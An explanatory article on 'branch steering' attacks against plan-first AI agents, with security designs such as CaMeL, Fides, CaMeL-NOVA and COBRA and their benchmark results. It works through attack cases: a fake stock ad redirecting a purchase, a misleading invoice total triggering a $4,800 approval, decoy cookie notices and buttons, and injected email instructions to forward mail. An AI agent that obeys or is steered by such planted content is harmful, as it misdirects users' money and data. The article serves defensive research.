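# Branch steering: attacks that make an AI agent take the wrong branch of its own plan

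## Agents, prompt injection and plans made in advance

Branch steering is an attack on AI agents that work from a plan prepared in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder printer ink from the office's usual shop, or from another seller if the shop has run out. The agent's plan includes both purchases and a check of the product page to decide between them. A rival seller pays for an advertisement on that page that looks like a stock notice and reads "sold out". The agent mistakes the advertisement for the shop's own notice, follows the second branch and buys from the rival, all without departing from its plan.

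### Agents and the observe-and-act loop

Here, an agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to take actions as well as answer questions. The model produces only text, and Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes how programs usually turn that text into actions. The developer gives the model a set format for requesting a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. A tool can be any operation the surrounding program is set up to carry out, such as sending a message, adding a calendar entry or fetching a web page.

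A computer-use agent operates software the way a person does. It looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and looks again. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these agents run on a loop modeled on a method called ReAct. Increasingly, they also call MCP tools, which are named operations that a service offers to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol.

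*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains all its observations (o) and actions (a) so far. It picks the next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which takes the whole context as input. The written reasoning is added to the context but changes nothing in the outside world. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text-based game and 10 on a web-navigation test.

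The observations in those experiments came from Wikipedia and from simulated environments, where nobody was trying to mislead the model. On the open web, any observation in the context may contain text written by a stranger. Since every action depends on the whole context, a sentence the agent reads at step 2 can still affect its choice at step 20.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in content that an agent reads, which the model then obeys as if the user had written it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project to be sent to the user's manager, and one of those emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt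 injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user types the rogue instructions. Branch steering concerns attacks planted in content that an honest user's agent reads, so "prompt injection" below always means the indirect kind.

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) says the weakness arises because trusted requests and untrusted text are joined in one stream of tokens. He knew of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while only processing the rest. Developers have tried training models to resist injection, marking untrusted text, and filtering it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve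 recent defences. Willison regards even a 99 per cent detection rate as a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the remaining one per cent.

Another remedy is to ask the user to approve each action, but Willison expected this to fail in practice because people who must approve everything soon click "OK" without reading.

### The dual-LLM design

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent in two instead of relying on the model's judgement. The planner takes the user's request and decides what to do, while the perception model reads the untrusted material. (Willison called them the privileged and quarantined LLMs, which many papers shorten to P-LLM and Q-LLM.) The perception model has no tools, and Willison assumed that it could be compromised at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

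To summarise the latest email, the planner tells the controller to fetch it and store it as VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the perception model, stores the output as VAR2, and reports that the summary is ready. The planner then tells the controller to display VAR2. The planner has used only the variable names and has not read the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the planner, which is the model that can use tools.

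Willison allowed one exception. The planner may see the perception model's answer if that model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller can verify that the answer is one of them. This blocks smuggled instructions, since a category name such as "invoice" can't contain one. But when the planner acts on the category, untrusted text determines what happens next, and branch steering exploits this.

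Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

### CaMeL: the whole plan as a program

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, in a paper from Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a working system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Its planner writes the entire task as a program in a restricted form of Python before any part of the agent opens untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter calls the tools, and the program uses the perception model like any other function, to extract structured information from a source.

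Willison gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner's program has three steps.

1. Get the last email and store it as *email*.
2. Ask the perception model for Bob's address in *email*, accept only something in the form of an email address, and store it as *address*.
3. Send a message to *address*, with a subject line and a body that the planner has already written out.

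| Part of the agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request and the descriptions of the tools | Write the program |
| Interpreter | The program, and the stored values as plain data | Call the tools that the program names |
| Perception model | The email and the question about it | Return one email address |

The email might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never receives this instruction, because it wrote the program from the user's request alone. The perception model does read it and may well be misled by it, but that model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an address from it. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the injected text cannot add one or change the reminder's wording.

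An injection can still change the address. Nikolaou and colleagues say that an injection that reaches the perception model can only alter the value that the program stores in a variable. Dongol, who analyses the dual-LLM design mathematically, takes the same view and assumes the worst case, that the attacker chooses the answers outright.

How much this matters depends on the task. A stranger who receives a meeting reminder gains little. But in the DeepMind paper's example, Bob has asked for a document, and the agent must take the document's name and Bob's address from a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can have the document sent elsewhere. Willison acknowledged that the 2023 design had this flaw, which he hadn't known about. CaMeL addresses it by labeling each value with its sources and checking the labels before a tool runs.

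The values an attacker can change also depend on what the user specified. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan fixes the recipient from the start, and the text of the message comes from the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry cannot redirect the message or add a second one, but it can rewrite the body at will, which is the reverse of the case with Bob.

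### Fides: one step at a time, with the data hidden

In Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, instead of writing a complete program first. This is much like ReAct, except that Fides hides some of the returned data. Fides labels every piece of data, and when a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has already seen, it stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Results that are as trustworthy as the existing context stay visible, so the planner sees more than it would in Willison's scheme.

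The planner can also query the perception model about a hidden value and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. It may then read the answer. Costa and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to read the three most recent emails and, if one contains a meeting request, create the calendar event. The planner fetches the emails into a hidden variable, uses the perception model to check for a meeting request, and reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, it has the perception model extract the date and participants into another hidden variable, which it passes to the calendar.

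A single yes or no seems unlikely to carry an injection, which is the argument given for letting the planner see the answer. But the answer also determines whether an event goes into the calendar, and anyone who can email the user can influence that answer.

Hiding data has a price. The Fides team measured it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and chat settings, with GPT-4o as the model. These runs used no policy checks, so hiding was the only protection:

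| Planner | Successful injections | Banking tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, everything visible | 152 | 98.8% |
| Tool results always hidden, no way to look inside | 0 | 57.4% |
| Fides, which may look inside | 21 | 65.0% |

The injection counts exclude cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored. The 21 injections against Fides succeeded because nothing in this setting stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable in full and continuing. No injection in the benchmark succeeded against the planner that could never open untrusted variables, but that planner failed many ordinary tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, and the team's later runs with OpenAI's stronger o1 completed more tasks. Some of the failures have nothing to do with the model's skill, because when the right next step depends on what an email contains, some part of the agent has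 to read it.

### Control-flow and data-flow integrity

Two terms from computer security describe what these designs protect and what they leave open.

An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it performs only actions in its approved plan. In conventional software, the term means that a running program can follow only the paths a policy permits. Peters-Gill and colleagues apply the idea to agents, where the paths are sequences of tool calls. CaMeL has this property. The order to forward the inbox failed because the program did not include forwarding.

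*Data-flow integrity* means that untrusted data cannot decide which approved branch runs or set security-critical values, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. A plan alone does not guarantee it. The false address for Bob violates it, and so does the false stock notice in the ink order, where the agent followed its plan exactly but bought from the wrong seller. Zingrillo and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, a standard prompt injection breaks control-flow integrity by introducing an action that the plan never specified, while branch steering breaks data-flow integrity without introducing a new instruction.

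Dongol uses "prompt injection" more broadly, counting an injection as successful if the agent makes a call that is not in its plan or if a value the plan uses is corrupted. The narrower usage is helpful because it separates these two problems, which call for different defences. The facts are not in dispute. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that in CaMeL untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, though it cannot add new ones.

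### Where the term comes from

Hanna Foerster and eight co-authors named branch steering in a January 2026 paper, revised in June. They had adapted CaMeL and Fides to computer-use agents, with a planner that writes branches for the screens it expects, and found that an attacker could exploit those branches. Two of the nine, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on CaMeL. Foerster, Shumailov, Yiren Zhao and Robert Mullins then joined Giulio Zingrillo on an October 2026 paper proposing COBRA, a defence that limits what each branch may do. That paper also introduces the first systematic benchmark for branch steering, so the same team designed both the defence and the main test of it.

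## Why a plan made in advance needs branches

CaMeL's program for the meeting reminder had three steps and no branches. The planner could write it without seeing any tool output because each tool returns a predictable type of result. A request for the last email returns an email, whatever the email contains. A computer-use agent works mostly through clicks and keystrokes, and the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that spot. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site.

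One example is a request for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. An agent can't tell from the request whether a browser is open, or at which site. An ordinary agent takes a screenshot to find out. A planner that never sees the screen has to write instructions for starting from the desktop, an empty browser tab, a weather site and an unrelated site. It also has to plan for possible later problems, such as a cookie notice covering the page, a search box with an unexpected label, or a click that does nothing.

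If each of ten steps could end on any of three screens, and every sequence of screens needed its own instructions, the planner would have to cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Foerster and colleagues argue that the plausible screens at any one step are few enough to list, even though the total number of possible screens has no practical limit. Branches can also rejoin. An agent that starts from the desktop and one that starts from an empty tab both soon reach a page of search results, and can then follow the same instructions.

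Some tasks still can't be planned in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out whatever steps a document lists, nobody can write the plan without reading the document. Foerster and colleagues accept this as a fundamental limit of the dual-LLM design.

### Observe, verify, act

CaMeL-NOVA, short for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", keeps CaMeL's planner, interpreter and perception model. It leaves out CaMeL's checks on where values come from, because a rule about "click" is of little use when a click has no fixed meaning. It adds calls for reading the screen and a long prompt that teaches the planner to use them in a set order.

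The plan starts with calls that observe the screen. `summarize_screenshot_content` sends the perception model a note of what to look for and returns a brief description of the screen. `get_page_text` and `get_page_elements` fetch the text and the list of buttons, links and fields from the software's internal structured description, which for a web page is the DOM.

The next call, `verify_hypothesis`, checks the description just fetched against a statement that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". An isolated language model compares the two texts under a fixed prompt and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter uses that result to select the branch. The model doesn't see the screen itself, so its verdict can be no more reliable than the description.

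The plan acts only after this. To click a button, it needs the button's position. The `find` call gives the perception model a verbal description of the button and gets back screen coordinates. A second call, `find_element_by_text`, looks for the same element in the structured description. The prompt recommends trying both calls in a loop with several wordings, since the planner can't know what the button is called.

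Two further checks catch mistakes. First, perception models trained to carry out whole tasks sometimes propose a later step too soon. Another model therefore compares the perception model's stated reasoning with the query and returns FAIL if they disagree. Second, the system compares the screen before and after each action. If nothing has changed, the plan can specify something else to try.

Foerster and colleagues derived the order of observing, verifying and acting from successful plans, which consistently put gathering information and testing assumptions before acting. They also added routines that almost every browser task needs to the prompt, such as dismissing cookie notices, checking whether a browser is already open and recovering from a failed click, so that the planner can concentrate on what is particular to the task.

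### A plan for one task

The task "Browse the natural products database" begins with a browser open at drugs.com, though the planner doesn't know this. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a plan for it that runs to several pages. Shortened, and with the wording simplified, it goes like this:

```
screen = summarize_screenshot_content("website, new tab or desktop?")

if verify_hypothesis(get_page_elements(), "a cookie notice is visible"):
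    for each likely wording of the accept button:
        find the button; if found, click it and skip the rest

if verify_hypothesis(screen, "a website is open"):
    find the site's own search box; type "natural products database"
    if not verify_hypothesis(get_page_text(), "the results are relevant"):
        search the web from the address bar
else if verify_hypothesis(screen, "this is the desktop"):
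    open the browser; search the web
else:
    search the web

check for a cookie notice again
find a link to COCONUT, Natural Products Atlas, NPASS or a similar site; click it
check for a cookie notice again

if verify_hypothesis(get_page_text(), "this is a natural products database"):
    find a Browse, Explore or Search control; if none, scroll and retry

if verify_hypothesis(get_page_text(), "the database is ready to browse"):
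    mark_done()
else:
    mark_fail()
```

On each run, the interpreter takes one route through this program. Starting at drugs.com, it skips the instructions for the desktop and uses the site's search box. If the box isn't there, it does a web search instead.

Foerster and colleagues present GPT-5's plan as a good one, and contrast it with a plan by Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they consider overconfident. The Gemini plan has no branch for a computer showing its desktop, and ends if the agent can't find a search bar. But even the GPT-5 plan may miss what the user wanted. The database is a section of drugs.com, several clicks down through "drugs & medications" and a list of categories. Branches help only with situations the planner foresaw, and GPT-5 didn't foresee that route. Its plan readily sends the agent to COCONUT or another outside database.

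### How much branching computer use requires

To measure how computer use differs from work with fixed tools, Foerster and colleagues analysed the plans as programs. They counted every tool call and if-statement, and traced the variables in each condition back to their origin. They did this for 886 CaMeL-NOVA plans for computer tasks, 886 plans from a simpler computer-use version with a generic prompt and no `verify_hypothesis`, and 242 CaMeL plans for the AgentDojo benchmark.

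| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | Computer use, generic prompt | Computer use, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading of the environment | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

CaMeL-NOVA plans contain nearly one branch for every tool call. Roughly half of the calls in a plan belong to fallbacks that don't execute in a given run.

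The team sorted the branch conditions into four kinds:

| What the condition tests | CaMeL-NOVA | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| A model's verdict on a statement, from `verify_hypothesis` or from `check_done`, which judges whether a task is finished | 22.9% | 6.3% |
| Whether an earlier click or keystroke worked | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| What a perception call returned, such as whether `find` located a button | 40.5% | 14.4% |
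| Values inside the plan, such as a loop counter | 9.4% | 79.4% |

An outsider can't influence a loop counter. The other three kinds depend on the state of the computer or on a model's description of it, and together they make up about 90 per cent of the conditions in CaMeL-NOVA plans, against about 20 per cent on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figures don't quite agree, since 1.9 model-dependent branches out of 3.7 is about half, not 20 per cent. Different ways of averaging over plans might explain this, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The contrast with computer use is large with either figure.

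The number of branches also varies by application. Plans for the Chrome browser have 52.3 branches on average, of which 33.7 depend on a model's reading. Plans for the word processor LibreOffice Writer average 22.6 branches, of which 12.0 depend on a model's reading. The agent is also most likely to encounter content from strangers in the browser.

### What the branches buy

The team measured usefulness on *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks in real applications. The agent works on a virtual computer, and a script inspects the result. Thirty of the tasks have no usable automatic check and count as successes by default, so only the other 339 can distinguish between agents.

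Foerster and colleagues first ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model from ByteDance, as an ordinary agent that looks at the screen before every action. It solved 60 of the 339 tasks. They then used the same model as the perception model in two dual-LLM agents and tested both on those 60 tasks. The agent with the generic prompt solved 11 in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), and the one with CaMeL-NOVA solved 35. On the first attempt alone, they solved 4 and 25, respectively.

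The agent with the generic prompt completed only short, self-contained tasks, such as changing a font size or installing a browser extension. On longer tasks, its plans had no way to catch an early error, so every later step failed too. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching, because CaMeL-NOVA's prompt also contains general advice on navigating websites and applications.

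The paper's best-known result is that the design can retain "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models. The ordinary agent in this comparison was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 109 of the 339 tasks in one attempt each. CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as its perception model, solved 62 of those 109 (56.9 per cent) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4 per cent) on the first attempt.

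The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience. Foerster and colleagues describe pass@k as an upper bound because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. They note that the planner can write several plans in parallel, since no plan depends on another failing, but unlike a test machine, a real mailbox or shopping account doesn't reset between attempts. The comparison puts CaMeL-NOVA at a disadvantage in one respect, because it covers only tasks that Claude had already solved once, and Claude would probably fail some of them on a second run.

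The other main claim is an improvement of up to 19 per cent for small open models. UI-TARS alone scored 24.4 per cent on the full benchmark, and CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS scored 29.0 per cent, a relative gain of 19 per cent. But CaMeL-NOVA also had a much stronger model as planner and three attempts at each task, while UI-TARS alone had one attempt. On the first attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 of the 339 checkable tasks, fewer than the 60 that UI-TARS solved alone.

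The choice of planner seems to matter more than the choice of perception model. CaMeL-NOVA solved 39 of the 60 tasks with UI-TARS, 40 with the larger open model OpenCUA-32B and 41 with Claude, given five attempts. In a test of nine planners on 17 tasks, all using UI-TARS, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest planners solved 4. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and the weak planners failed by leaving out fallbacks for unexpected screens.

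### How the scores compare with current agents

These baselines are now out of date. When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model solved 12.24 per cent of its tasks and people solved about 72 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7 per cent in tests by Foerster and colleagues, who allowed 15 steps per task to save time and money. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, lists the same model at 42.9 per cent with 15 steps, 58.1 per cent with 50 and 62.9 per cent with 100. The step limit therefore explains most, but not all, of the gap between 37.7 per cent and the published 58.1 per cent.

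By August 2026, Yutori listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent and the best system at 90.2 per cent, both well above the human rate. Researchers have moved on to longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at roughly 1.6 hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3 per cent on a subset of the tasks in a later version, 2.1, with credit for partial completion.

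Foerster and colleagues expect better reasoning models to make better planners, with no change to the architecture. But newer models still complete fewer tasks when they have to plan before seeing the screens. When Zingrillo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 for both roles in COBRA, their plan-first agent, it completed 140 of 361 tasks, while the same model completed 184 as an ordinary agent. Those tasks were short, and a planner would have to anticipate many more screens in a 250-step task.

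### Fides-NOVA

A planner that works one step at a time doesn't have to write every branch in advance. Foerster and colleagues tried this with Fides, starting from a strict version that hides every result from the planner, including yes-or-no answers. In CaMeL, the interpreter follows a finished program, so it can take a branch without the planner knowing which. Fides has no such program. In strict Fides, the planner can't read the answers, so it can only issue a fixed sequence of actions, which works badly for computer use.

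The Fides-NOVA variant lets the planner read yes-or-no answers about the environment. This weakens the isolation, because enough such answers can reveal anything. Twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. Fides-NOVA therefore stops after 15 actions on the interface or 70 calls of any kind, and lets the planner use each stored result at most five times.

With UI-TARS as the perception model, Fides-NOVA solved 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 25 and 39. Over 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Fides-NOVA used 29.6 times as many, because its planner rereads the whole history at every step. Outside models cost $5.40 for CaMeL-NOVA and $76.07 for Fides-NOVA.

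For an attacker, the two designs offer much the same opening, because in both the answers decide what the agent does next.

### Predictable routines

The fallbacks keep a plan going on an unfamiliar screen by making the next step depend on what the screen shows. Anyone who controls part of the screen, such as by buying an advertisement, can try to influence that step. To do so deliberately, the attacker needs some idea of what the plan will check for.

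Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the user's task and the available calls, and can roughly predict the plan. They chose this as a worst case but consider it realistic. A website supports a limited number of tasks, and its owner may have records of how visitors move through it. There are also few useful ways to query a screen, and planners tend to solve similar problems in similar ways.

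Their own measurements only partly support the last point. They compared plans written for the same task by dividing the number of complete routes that two plans share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.044 for CaMeL-NOVA, against 0.393 on AgentDojo, so an attacker could seldom predict a whole route. But the mix of calls was very similar from plan to plan, at 0.837 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. With the generic prompt, the plans were less reliable but also less alike, and the two figures were 0.001 and 0.346.

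Zingrillo and colleagues suggest training planners on computer use instead of adding more contingencies to the prompt. This training might produce better plans, but a planner that has learned a standard way to dismiss a cookie notice would presumably repeat that method just as often.

An attacker doesn't need to know the agent's whole route. In GPT-5's plan for the natural products database, the agent looks for a cookie notice three times, on whatever page is open, and clicks the button that the perception model locates. An advertiser on one of those pages can prepare for that click without knowing the user's task.

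## How false observations select a branch

A fake "sold out" notice changes the agent's answer to a question, which sends it down a different branch, while a fake cookie notice changes where the agent clicks, possibly on a branch it would have taken anyway. Both are branch steering, although the two main papers on the subject define the term differently.

### Two definitions

Foerster and colleagues describe an attacker who manipulates what an agent observes to trigger a branch that is valid under the approved plan but malicious. Read literally, this description covers only the choice between branches, but they apply it more broadly. They name two calls that an attacker can exploit: `verify_hypothesis`, which tests a statement, and `find`, which locates an element. Both attacks they built, one using fake cookie notices and the other using altered images, exploit `find`.

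Zingrillo and colleagues explicitly use the wider definition, in which hostile data either satisfies a branch condition or fills in a parameter of an action, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. The false address for Bob therefore counts as branch steering, even though CaMeL's program for the meeting reminder has no branches. One group of attacks in their benchmark changes a value in a web request but leaves the action and its destination as planned.

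*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate attacks. In "branch divergence", false facts lead an agent to the wrong side of an if-else choice. For example, a user asks for a bank transfer only if the account balance exceeds $5,000, and the attacker plants conflicting information in the data that the agent reads. In "parameter manipulation", false data ends up in a tool call. For example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "correction" in the transaction record changes the total, so the agent sends the wrong amount. Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on agents that don't write a complete plan in advance, so the problem is older and broader than the dual-LLM design.

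The wider definition is more useful for judging defences, because a system that protected only the choice of branch would still send Bob's document to a stranger. From here on, "branch steering" has this wider meaning.

Untrusted data can also influence an agent without any attack. For example, the agent uses an accurate stock notice to choose which seller gets the ink order, as the user wants. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, makes this point about integrity in general. The classical rule is that untrusted inputs must not influence trusted outputs, but a useful agent breaks this rule by design when it pays the amount stated on an invoice that an attacker may have written. Data-flow integrity likewise forbids untrusted data from influencing the choice of branch, so an agent can violate it with accurate data while doing what the user wants.

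### An invoice with two totals

The following example is invented. An office worker asks an agent to approve an invoice if its total is at most $500, and otherwise to send it to the manager. Before the agent opens the invoice, the planner writes this:

```
open_page("invoice 1042")
total = read_number("the invoice total")
if total <= 500:
    button = find("the Approve button")
else:
    button = find("the Send to manager button")
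click(button)
mark_done()
```

The perception model handles `read_number` and `find`, and the interpreter handles everything else. The supplier has written a short summary at the top of the invoice page and filled in a payment record on another tab. When someone approves an invoice, the accounts system ignores the summary and pays the amount in the record.

| Invoice | Summary on the page | Amount payable | Value of `total` | Is `total` at most 500? | Button clicked |
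|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, small | $480 | $480 | 480 | Yes | Approve |
| Honest, large | $4,800 | $4,800 | 4,800 | No | Send to manager |
| Misleading | $480 | $4,800 | 480 | Yes | Approve |

With the misleading invoice, the perception model reads the summary correctly and reports 480. The interpreter compares 480 with 500, looks for the Approve button and clicks it. Every call and returned value could be identical to those for the small honest invoice, so someone reading a log of the plan's calls could not tell the two invoices apart. But the accounts system pays $4,800, and the manager never sees the invoice.

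The misleading page shows "$480" where the reader expects a number, and it contains no instruction to any model. The agent also takes only planned actions, because the planner wrote the approval step for invoices of up to $500.

Control-flow integrity therefore holds for all three invoices, but strict data-flow integrity does not, because a figure the supplier wrote selects the branch each time. This does no harm with the two honest invoices.

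### From the page to the action

The false total passes through five steps before it causes a payment:

1. The attacker controls some of the content that the agent will see. Zingrillo and colleagues list advertisements, reviews, comments, marketplace listings, incoming messages and attachments, and an attacker can supply any of these without taking over the server. In the example, it is the supplier's summary.
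2. The perception model reports on that content. The call determines whether the report is a number, a position, a yes or no, or a short text.
3. The interpreter stores the report in a variable of the plan. Here, `total` becomes 480.
4. The interpreter uses the variable, either to test a branch condition or to supply a click target or another argument.
5. The agent acts, and something changes outside the plan. Here, the accounts system pays the supplier.

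After the third step, the plan has only the number 480. Unless the system attaches a provenance label, nothing records that the number came from the person who wants to be paid.

Checking the type of an observation does little to stop false ones. In COBRA, each step that reads the screen declares the type of answer it expects, such as a price or a date. The perception model must return that type or report that the information isn't visible, and COBRA stops with an error if the answers remain malformed. This prevents some guessing and keeps a sentence of text from being accepted as a price, but a false price of 480 would still pass the check.

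The comparison with 500 also works correctly. COBRA's interpreter evaluates branch conditions with ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same input but cannot detect that the input is false. Foerster and colleagues observe that when a plan relies on such checks, the perception model's output in effect becomes a control signal. The planner has already defined what each branch does, and the reported value determines which one runs.

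### Tests, locations and arguments

A false value can enter a plan as the result of a test, the location of an element or the value of an argument. These three cases differ in how precise the false value has to be.

An attacker can change the result of a threshold test with any value on the other side of the threshold. The supplier could write $480, $200 or $499.99, and the agent would approve the invoice. Some tests are even easier to manipulate. In GPT-5's plan for the natural products database, the agent searches the current site and then checks whether the page shows relevant results. If the check returns anything other than OK, the agent runs a general web search. An attacker who wanted the agent to leave the site would only have to make the results look doubtful.

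If the agent gets a false location, it can take the right branch and still click the wrong thing. Suppose the summary on the large honest invoice contained a picture of a "Send to manager" button that linked to the supplier's website. The interpreter would correctly take the branch for large invoices and call `find`. If the perception model returned the position of the picture, the agent would click it and leave the accounts site, and the manager would receive nothing.

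A failed search for an element can also change which branch the agent takes. Many plans try another method when `find` returns no position, so an attacker who can cover or disguise a button may make the agent use that method without giving it a false position.

An attacker who tampers with an argument usually needs an exact value. To get Bob's document, the attacker needs the perception model to return an address the attacker has access to, and one wrong letter would make the attack fail. An amount of money can be less exact, since a thief may accept any large sum. Wang and colleagues describe changing an argument this way as promoting untrusted data into the parameters of a trusted tool call.

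The misleading invoice works because the agent tests one figure and the accounts system pays another. If the plan also had the agent type `total` into a payment form, the same number would choose the branch and set the amount, so a false total of $480 would get the invoice approved but pay the supplier only $480.

### False reports and false content

The supplier could also get the invoice approved with an honest summary. Suppose the page plainly shows $4,800, but the supplier makes the perception model report 480, perhaps by adding text addressed to the model or changing the image in a way a person would hardly notice. The plan receives the same false number as before, but this time the model has misreported the page, whereas with the misleading invoice it accurately reported a false statement.

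Hidden text addressed to the perception model is an instruction, but it can change only the value that the model reports. Branch steering can still be described as an attack without new instructions if "new instructions" means additions to the plan.

The two cases need different remedies. If the perception model never misread a screen, it would output $4,800 from the honest summary, and the agent would send the invoice to the manager. But it would also correctly output $480 from the misleading invoice, and the agent would approve it. To prevent that, the plan would have to use the payment record instead of the summary, or get the figure from someone other than the supplier.

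Dongol gives a mathematical account of which failures come from a model's obedience. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted content, although it still reads that content as data. The agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can't make it do anything that some attacker couldn't also make the reference agent do, given the same trusted inputs. (The definition also takes account of the order of trusted inputs and effects, so paying before the user cancels differs from paying afterwards.)

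In the example, the user asks for payment of an invoice that Bob has emailed. The reference agent pays once, and the invoice determines who receives the money and how much. Dongol considers what happens when the real agent obeys instructions hidden in the invoice:

- An instruction to change the payee to Mallory doesn't violate relative integrity. An attacker could get the same payment from the reference agent by writing Mallory's name in the payee field.
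- An instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000 does violate it, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.
- An instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards also violates it, since the reference agent never deletes anything for this task.

The invented invoice passes this test in both versions. The reference agent would approve an invoice whose summary lists $480, and the supplier can write one, so the supplier gains nothing by fooling the model that it couldn't gain by lying in the summary. Dongol doesn't treat such an agent as safe. If an attack works equally well on the reference agent, the weakness is in something the two agents share, such as the plan, and needs to be fixed there.

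Unlike the supplier, the advertiser in the ink order can't edit the shop's stock notice, and so has to make the perception model misread the notice or mistake an advertisement for it. A better perception model would help against this attack. Zingrillo and colleagues describe a similar problem with prices. If a checkout request contains only the item codes, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review may show a similar-looking figure. The perception model might copy every digit correctly and still take the price from the wrong place.

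An attacker can also benefit from fooling a model when they lack information that an honest user would have. Dongol models a support desk that helps customers only after a language model checks their credentials. An injection that makes the model accept any customer passes the test of relative integrity, because a customer with the right credential would get the same help. It fails a stricter test, *relative robustness*, which requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both what the attacker learns and what the agent does. The model accepts a genuine credential only when it matches the valid one, but it accepts the injection whatever the valid credential is, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. One input recorded in Tensor Trust, a prompt-injection game, worked this way.

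The existing experiments don't show which kind of falsehood is more dangerous in practice. Zingrillo and colleagues group their attacks by the part of COBRA that should stop them, and do not separate attacks in which the agent misreads the screen from those in which it accurately reads false information.

### What the attacker must know or guess

The supplier can expect the recipient's agent to decide whether to approve the invoice, and may guess without seeing the plan that small invoices need less scrutiny. It doesn't need to know the names of the agent's functions or the exact limit of $500, since a lower figure is more likely to fall under whatever limit applies. The attack depends on which figure the agent reads. If the planner had written `read_number("the amount payable")` and the agent had opened the payment record, the false summary would have had no effect.

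Foerster and colleagues grant the attacker more knowledge than that, including a rough prediction of the plan. The attacker can't reach the planner, but may own a whole website or control only an advertisement, forum post or review on a trusted one. They don't assume that the attacker controls every site the agent visits, and they restrict their attacks to browser tasks. They grant the attacker so much knowledge because a defence that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against a less informed one. However, an attack that succeeds with a good prediction of the plan may fail for someone who has to guess.

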